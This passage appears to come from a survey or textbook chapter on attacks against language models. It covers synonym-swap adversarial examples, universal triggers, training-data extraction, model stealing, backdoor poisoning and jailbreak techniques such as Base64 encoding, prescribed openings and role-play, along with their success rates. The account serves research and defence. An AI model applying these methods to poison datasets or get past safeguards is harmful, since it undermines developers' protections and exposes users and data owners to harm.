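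Swapping whole words was much harder. To keep the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech, and they did not swap common function words. One or two swaps under these rules changed a film-review classifier's answer on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Do synonym attacks keep the meaning?

Other researchers soon reported far higher success rates with synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), published at the AI conference AAAI in 2020, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the answer. Starting with the most important, it tries replacing each with up to 50 words that have similar vectors. It keeps only replacements that have the same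 part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough in meaning, as measured by a separate model. The main target was BERT, a pretrained language model that had recently set records in text classification. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on five classification tasks from 86–98% to 7–19%.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to check the altered texts. For film reviews, the judges rated the similarity of the altered and original sentences at 0.91 out of 1, and they gave both versions the same label 92% of the time.

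Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to such studies asking whether two passages were similar, because people may say yes just because only a few words differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), breeds successive generations of altered texts and keeps the most successful. It averaged 2.70. In one of TextFooler's successes, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its verdict to negative, as many readers would. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the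 earlier attack.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with stricter limits. They used people's ratings to set higher minimum similarities for words and sentences, and rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker caught. The table gives the results against BERT. In the last two tasks, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

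| Task | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

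The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Loose limits also explained why TextFooler had seemed better than the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. When both had the same limits, the older search succeeded slightly more often on film-review sentences (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits, and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones), but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

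Others reached similar conclusions. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks it examined fooled the classifier, but often with unnatural language or a change in the correct label. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked people whether single word swaps from four attacks kept the meaning. For TextFooler, people accepted 24% of swaps shown in context. If swaps are independent, a text with two swaps would keep its meaning only about 6% of the time (0.24²). Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of all the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

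Many of the supposed synonyms did not mean the same thing as the words they replaced. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 swaps made by an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a dictionary database. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the word as used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

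The stricter success rates are not exact either. Hauser and colleagues found that the limits set by Morris and colleagues also exclude swaps that people accept, while Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores and grammar checkers let many bad swaps through. A change of meaning also doesn't always change the correct label. A scathing review of a film is still negative if "film" becomes "book", so some of the attacks that failed these tests did expose real errors. Even so, there is strong evidence that the early success rates greatly exaggerated how easily harmless rewording fools BERT. In one example from Morris and colleagues, though, changing "film" to "films" turned a negative verdict positive.

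### One phrase for many inputs

The dispute over meaning matters less if the attacker cares only about the output. Tianxing He and James Glass had already taken this view in 2018, when they searched for any input that could make a dialogue model insult or threaten its user, whether or not it resembled an existing input. For each word in the input, their search used the gradient to pick 100 candidate replacements and ran the model on each. On a technical-support model, it found inputs that elicited up to 82.8% of the ordinary replies they targeted.

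He and Glass found no input that made the chat model they tested give any of 1,000 hostile replies when it always chose the most probable next word. Many chat programs instead draw words at random according to their probabilities. For 10.2% of the hostile replies, they found a plausible input after which every word of the reply was at least as probable as an average word in real conversation. They suggested that training had only taught the model what to say, without teaching it what to avoid.

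Wallace and colleagues looked for a single phrase that would work on any input. They called it a universal trigger, adapting an idea from image research. For a trigger a, inputs t and a wrong answer y* that the attacker wants, the search minimises the average loss

E_t [ L(y*, f(a; t)) ],

where f(a; t) is the model's output when the trigger comes before the input. It starts from a dummy phrase such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of inputs. It then applies the swap formula from HotFlip to each position, this time looking for the largest fall in loss, because the attacker wants the model to give y*. Finding the trigger takes white-box access, but anyone can then use it without seeing the model.

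Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search for those words excluded any that express sentiment. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, adding one word made a model label as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. The same word reduced another model's accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%, although that model was not used in the search.

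The triggers worked on SNLI largely because of its training data. Some words appear mostly in sentences labelled as contradictions, and the models had learned to rely on them. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and added the words most strongly associated with that label, accuracy fell to between 1% and 4%. Triggers can therefore show what a model has learned across a whole dataset, which an attack on one sentence can't easily do.

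On SQuAD, each trigger contained the attacker's desired answer. One trigger made the target system answer "New York" to 46.7% of "where" questions. With "Los Angeles" in place of "New York" and the other words unchanged, the rate was 49.2%. The success rate for "why" questions was lower, at 31.6%. The 72% given for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a different system, on which Wallace and colleagues had tried removing words from the trigger to find the most effective version.

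Wallace and colleagues' last target was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2019. They tried to make it produce a type of content, because a model that continues text has no label to flip and no phrase could make it produce the same sentence after every input. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made such statements more probable. The trigger they found was nonsense, but 63 of 100 texts that the smallest GPT-2 model generated after it were explicitly racist. One of its tokens named a racial group, but that token alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of texts. The full trigger also produced explicit racism in 58% of texts from a model about three times as large.

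However, nonsense is easy to spot, so *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used triggers that read more naturally. The problem remained in 2026, when *Universal Adversarial Triggers* addressed it for sentiment classifiers and noted that simple rules can detect the phrases from 2019.

The same search can also make a model more useful. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, including Wallace, EMNLP 2020) used it to find phrases that draw out what a model had already learned. The researchers combined a film review, a few trigger tokens and a blank into one text, then classified the review by the probabilities the model assigned to words that could fill the blank. At each step, the search used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, ran the model on each, and kept the best. With the resulting phrase, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classified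 91.4% of reviews correctly without further training, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. The phrase was again close to gibberish. Zou and colleagues later adapted this search to find jailbreaks for chat models.

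## Extracting and poisoning training data

AutoPrompt drew out general knowledge a model had learned in training. Language models also store specific passages of their training text, sometimes word for word, and extraction attacks try to recover them. Poisoning attacks add text to the training data to change what the model learns.

### What counts as memorised

Training makes real text more probable, so every language model memorises something, such as how to spell, but researchers use the word more narrowly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. Researchers usually test for extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checking whether it produces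 the other 50.

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018, published at USENIX Security in 2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues showed that a small network can memorize a secret from a single sentence in its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network on the result. The network had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset, but it still completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first few digits.

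To measure the effect, they inserted random sequences called canaries into training data. They then ranked each canary by probability among all the similar sequences that they could have inserted. If there are R possible canaries,

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ (rank of the inserted canary),

where rank 1 is the most probable. One canary contained a nine-digit number, so R was a billion. The inserted number came first, for the maximum exposure of about 30. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

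The networks memorized the canaries early in training, well before they reached their best performance. This suggests the cause was not overtraining, in which a developer trains a network for so long that it gets worse at predicting new text. Google used the test on Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages.

### 604 passages from GPT-2

Many researchers still expected large models to be safe. Developers trained them on huge datasets, removed duplicate documents and went through the data only a few times. GPT-2's loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, which suggested that it had memorised very little. In their 2020 extraction paper, Carlini and colleagues argued that this average could hide individual passages that the model knew by heart. Their study had four steps:

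1. Generate 200,000 samples of text from GPT-2 in each of three ways, one of which started each sample with a few words from the web.
2. Rank each set by six different measures of how likely a sample was to be memorised.
3. Choose 100 samples from the top 1,000 in each of the 18 rankings, for 1,800 candidates in all.
4. Search for the candidates on the web, then have GPT-2's creators check them against the training data.

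The simplest measure was perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

which is low when the model predicts each token easily. But perplexity is also low for text that repeats itself or counts from 1 to 100. A better measure compared it with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink the same text. Repetitive text compresses well. If GPT-2 predicts a passage easily but zlib can't shrink it much, the model has probably seen it before.

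Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised passages. The best method, which used web text as prompts and ranked the samples with zlib, found 67 memorised passages in 100 candidates, compared with 9 in 100 for samples generated from an empty prompt and ranked by perplexity alone. The passages included news, software licences and computer logs, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. Some passages appeared in only one document in the training set. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones.

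### Deployed chat models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the 604 passages made up only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. They suspected that earlier attacks had worked far better, and that checking by hand had missed most of the results. They automated the check, counting any string of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training set. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data and recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct strings per model.

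OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared its output with 9 terabytes of web text. At first, only 0.02% of the output tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, belonged to copied strings, against about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format. Then they found a kind of prompt that made the chat model drop its conversational style and produce training text 150 times as often. With $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. When they tested outputs for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

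They then took the 1,000 longest passages and gave both models each one without its last 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5% of them and the related model 75%. Chat training had therefore hidden the memorised text without removing it, and a developer who ran only the usual test would have thought the chat model safe. The earlier prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

Newer models still leak training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, despite their safeguards. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from openly released models.

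### Memory or good guessing?

A capable model may also produce a training passage because the passage is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a short prompt that draws out a given sentence does not prove the model memorised it. The search method works on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also works on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

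Their remedy is to compare each passage with similar text that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training data was collected. With N such controls, a passage gets the value

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

where the score is the probability that the model produces the text. With 99 controls, one of which scores at least as high as the passage, p is 2/100, or 2%. A small value is evidence of memorisation, provided that the controls really are comparable. A large value doesn't show that the model has forgotten the passage, since another prompt might still bring it out.

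Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10-token endings of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 7.54% of the endings it had trained on and 1.84% of those it had not, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. This casts doubt on extraction claims based on short strings. The problem matters less for the ChatGPT result, because Nasr and colleagues chose their 50-token minimum after finding no accidental overlaps longer than 25 tokens in newly published news articles.

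For books, the comparison showed more memorisation than an attacker could extract in practice. With Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model had only a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing it, or 10⁻²⁷ for some books. At 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 10²¹ attempts on average. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

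### Recovering part of the model

Attackers may also want the model itself, which is expensive to train. In model stealing, they use its answers to build a copy that performs about as well or to work out the original weights. Before 2024, methods for recovering weights worked only on networks much smaller and simpler than commercial language models.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (ICML 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only h and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

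The last layer is only a small part of a model. LLaMA 7B, an openly available model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096, so its last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. An attacker who recovers it can't run a copy of the model, but does learn the network's width, which the company may have kept secret. How much more an attacker could recover is partly a theoretical question. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies whether an efficient method can recover simplified models from queries alone.

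### Planting a backdoor

Attackers often poison training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model otherwise acts normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. The attacker can choose a natural phrase, such as a product's name, that other people will type themselves, whereas the universal triggers of 2019 worked only if someone added them to each input.

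Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, published at NAACL 2021, also wanted the poisoned examples to be hard to find. They wrote the attacker's task as two nested problems:

min over D_poison of L_adv(θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ).

In the inner problem, the developer trains the model as usual on clean and poisoned data together, which produces the weights θ*. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples that best cause the desired error. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate, so Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect from a single training step.

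"Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models" tested whether planted training examples could make a film-review classifier treat any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. Adding 50 examples that contained the film's title to a training set of 67,439 made the classifier mislabel all 100 negative test sentences. Adding 50 that shared no tokens with the title, so that nobody could find them by searching for it, made it mislabel 49%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. A model that writes text was harder to control. After 150 concealed examples were added to a dialogue model's training data, nearly 20% of its statements about the "Apple iPhone" were negative.

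Instruction tuning lets a backdoor spread from one task to others. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, ICML 2023) poisoned five of the ten datasets used to train a model, then tested it on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all negative texts that mentioned James Bond, including insults and hate speech. About 100 poisoned examples could be enough. With that number, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million, because larger models learn more readily from a few examples, including poisoned ones.

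According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive standard safety training.

### Getting into the dataset

All of these experiments assumed that the attacker could add examples to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated how an attacker could do this in practice and found two weaknesses.

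Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Developers download the pictures separately, perhaps years later. By then, some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

The other weakness affects text. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site taken on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in a Wikipedia snapshot. They knew of no real attack of either kind on a web-scale dataset.

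### A near-constant number of documents

Work on poisoning during pretraining had usually measured the attacker's contribution as a share of the data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same share, which made larger models seem safer.

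Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

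The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 7,000 such documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. Someone could plausibly put 250 documents online, but 155,000 would be far more difficult.

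Souly and colleagues suggest that the number hardly changes because two effects may roughly cancel. Clean text may dilute the poison, but larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

The pattern held in other settings. The researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed.

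However, the pretraining experiments produced only gibberish or a change of language. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the conclusion to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. They call earlier evidence on this inconclusive, because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining and Zhang and colleagues trained their larger models on relatively little data.

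The share of poisoned data does matter if the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It followed an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They proved that a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε, so that doubling the poison would do four times the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. They attribute this to rare examples that carry much of what the model learns. There is no conflict with Souly and colleagues' result, because a model can learn a response to one rare trigger without getting noticeably worse at everything else.

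### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against extraction is deduplication, since models are more likely to memorise text that they see many times, but its benefit has been limited. Extraction worked on GPT-2 even though OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from its training data. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, an open family of models, trained with and without deduplication. Their estimate of the total number of extractable strings was 5% lower for the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model and barely lower for the 6.9-billion one, and both deduplicated models produced memorised text slightly more often. They blame the coarse method of deduplication. Matching individual passages would be more thorough but takes far more computing. Nasr and colleagues searched 9 terabytes of text for matching strings in their own study, and the whole evaluation took three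 weeks on a 176-core machine.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set S of possible trained models, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. When both are close to zero, training is almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without the record, so the model can be used to learn very little about that record. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise.

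In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues found that differentially private training was the only method they tried that completely removed unintended memorisation. Stopping training early and other common ways to prevent overfitting did not. But private training made the models less useful. The GPT-2 study adds that it takes longer and that models learn less about rare cases, and notes that the developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not use it. The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each web page is one record, a phone number that appears on fifty pages gets much weaker protection.

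Developers can defend against poisoning by filtering the training data. Wallace and colleagues looked for poisoned examples by their high perplexity, or by their similarity to inputs the model got wrong. Either method easily found about half of the poisoned examples, but finding 90% required inspecting a large part of the training set. Stopping training early also weakened the attack, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Wan and colleagues removed the examples with the highest loss, which eliminated much of the poisoned data along with a moderate amount of good data.

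Filtering is harder at the scale of pretraining. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned document in the 260-billion-token dataset but wrongly flags 1% of clean text. It would discard 2.6 billion clean tokens to remove 420,000 poisoned ones, or about 6,200 clean tokens for each poisoned one. Some poisoned documents may also contain nothing obviously suspicious. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learns a response that never appears in the training data.

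For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that developers can reject any file that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in their study adopted the idea. But the check also rejects images that their owners have only resized or cropped. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding back new edits until moderators have had time to correct them, though the delay makes the data less up to date.

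If poison gets through anyway, further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly reduced the attack's success. The rate of decline varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data, and they could not explain why.

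## Jailbreaks and why safety training fails

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In most prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider instead. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define jailbreaks more formally in *Jailbroken*. Given a request P for something the developer has ruled out, the attacker sends a modified request P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P.

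Unlike an adversarial example, a jailbreak has no correct label to check against. The model may make no error at all, and an accurate recipe for a poison is more harmful than a mistaken one, so somebody has to decide which outputs are harmful. The attacker also doesn't have to stay close to an original input. Wei and colleagues add that one jailbreak often works for many different requests, and that people can usually read and understand it.

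Some attacks meet the definition but gain the user nothing. For example, a user might paste in a harmful text and get the model to repeat it, even though the developer trained the model to refuse such requests. Rando and colleagues call these attacks trivial because they reveal no meaningful new weakness, and note that researchers have no agreed standard for which inputs count as valid attacks.

A user can also split a forbidden task into innocent questions and combine the answers afterwards. If the developer allows each answer, this is not a jailbreak, even though the user ends up with the forbidden result. Mia and colleagues describe an attack called Jigsaw Puzzles, which splits up a harmful request but then reconstructs it, so the model sees the whole task. An answer to the reconstructed request is an answer to the original, so this attack counts as a jailbreak.

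The third case is a reply that complies but is useless. Wei and colleagues count it as a successful jailbreak if it is on topic, because they study whether refusals hold and don't grade answers for accuracy. Someone estimating the danger would not count it. Usefulness is hard to judge even for people, since few can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Many early jailbreak figures are therefore a much better measure of how often refusals fail than of how harmful the answers were.

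### Red teaming in 2022

Companies began looking for harmful output before most people had used a chatbot. They called this red teaming, a term that *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces to US military simulations in the 1960s. Earlier researchers had made language models produce insults and racist text, but often with strings of words that no ordinary user would type. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, which appeared at EMNLP that year, instead looked for natural questions that led to harmful replies. Their method had three steps:

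1. One language model writes test questions.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A classifier flags the harmful answers.

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the questions. The classifier judged 18,444 of the replies to half a million questions offensive, or 3.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to train the question writer to provoke offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it repeated one topic that worked.

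The untrained question writer also found failures on innocent questions. Only 2.3% of its questions were offensive, compared with 36% of the questions paid human testers wrote for an earlier dataset. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different faults and developers should use both. But the method can find only failures that its classifier flags as harmful.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to talk with models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and get them to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies. Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness on these choices and used its scores to make other models safer. They collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 workers.

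Models trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by those same scores, which they had been trained to raise. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The hardest system to attack at any size generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, but it tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

Ganguli and colleagues also asked other people to judge 1,000 of the attacks. Their agreement on how well an attack had worked was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Two researchers could therefore read the same conversations and disagree about the success rate.

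Anthropic's staff found another kind of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. When they asked the model to play a malevolent character, it would produce offensive text to suit the part. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to the model's helpfulness, an idea that Wei and colleagues later developed.

### Jailbreaks written by users

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began writing and sharing jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published at the security conference CCS in 2024) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites or in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, written or posted by 803 user accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) recruited 92 participants with varied expertise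 to study how people write jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, and often combined several techniques. Some told the model it had special privileges, while others misstated the purpose of the request or set up a fictional scene. Shen and colleagues tested them on six models with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The five most effective worked 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

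Success rates in individual areas differed widely from the average. Political lobbying had the highest rate across the six models (85.5%), followed by legal opinions (79.4%). A company may have good reasons to prohibit these uses, but few people would call a legal opinion dangerous, and developers may have put less effort into training models to refuse such requests.

OpenAI responded, and on the version of ChatGPT it released on 6 November 2023, 70.9% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time. But Shen and colleagues found that rewording the most effective ones made them effective again. Changing 5% of the words raised their success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Whatever OpenAI had added seemed to detect particular wordings better than the idea behind them.

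### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues asked why safety training leaves these gaps, and proposed two causes. They called the first competing objectives. The argument goes as follows:

1. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe.
2. These aims sometimes conflict, and training trades them off without giving safety absolute priority.
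3. A user can write a request that makes a refusal break an instruction, or makes it a very unlikely continuation of the text.
4. For some of these requests the other aims outweigh safety, so the model answers.

The second premise follows from how developers train. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, that training maximises

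E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + μ · E[log π(text)].

The first term rewards replies y that people prefer. The second penalises the model π for moving away from the model it started as, π₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The third rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. A refusal that increases the reward in the first term may score worse on the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the most reward that training can gain for a given divergence.

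One attack in this group tells the model how to begin its reply. The model complies because the opening looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal would rarely follow such an opening. Another attack sets style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

The second proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model learns to handle kinds of input on which it has not been trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learn it from web text and can follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests in Base64. Attackers can exploit the same gap with ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats.

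To test these ideas, they took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, which the companies had used to improve their models. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows how often the models gave an on-topic answer.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening that suggests agreement | 22% | 0% |
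| Prescribed opening that is only a greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play jailbreak | 75% | 0% |
| The combination that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The greeting and the reversed rules are controls. If any unusual instruction could distract the model, they should have worked about as well as the attacks, but they did not. This supports the first explanation, although the 22% and 6% for GPT-4 are only seven and two successes out of 32 requests. In the last row, the attacker has 28 tries per request, so no single attack was this successful. On 317 other requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of requests on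 GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

Role-play attacks had a zero success rate against Claude, probably because of training aimed at that kind of attack, since Claude also refused a harmless request in the same form. The training blocked this method but did not block the others, and it made the model somewhat less useful.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's internals or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. An attack can work for reasons other than the one its designer intended. The two causes also overlap in practice. Base64 worked best when the reply was also in Base64, which suggests that the start of the reply mattered as well as the unfamiliar input.

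Later work has mostly built on the second cause. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) argues that safety training contains few multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't cover harmful requests spread over several turns. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by the kinds of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined. Its reasoning is that combining them moves the input further from anything in safety training.

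### Would larger models be safer?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve either problem. Training a larger model on the same objective still trades safety against other goals, and the larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, and most of its other replies showed that it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34%.

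By contrast, the popular role-play jailbreak in the table worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%). This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns scale alone, because OpenAI had also given GPT-4 more safety training. For the same reason, the argument is compatible with Ganguli and colleagues' finding that larger models trained for safety were harder to attack. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differed in much more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

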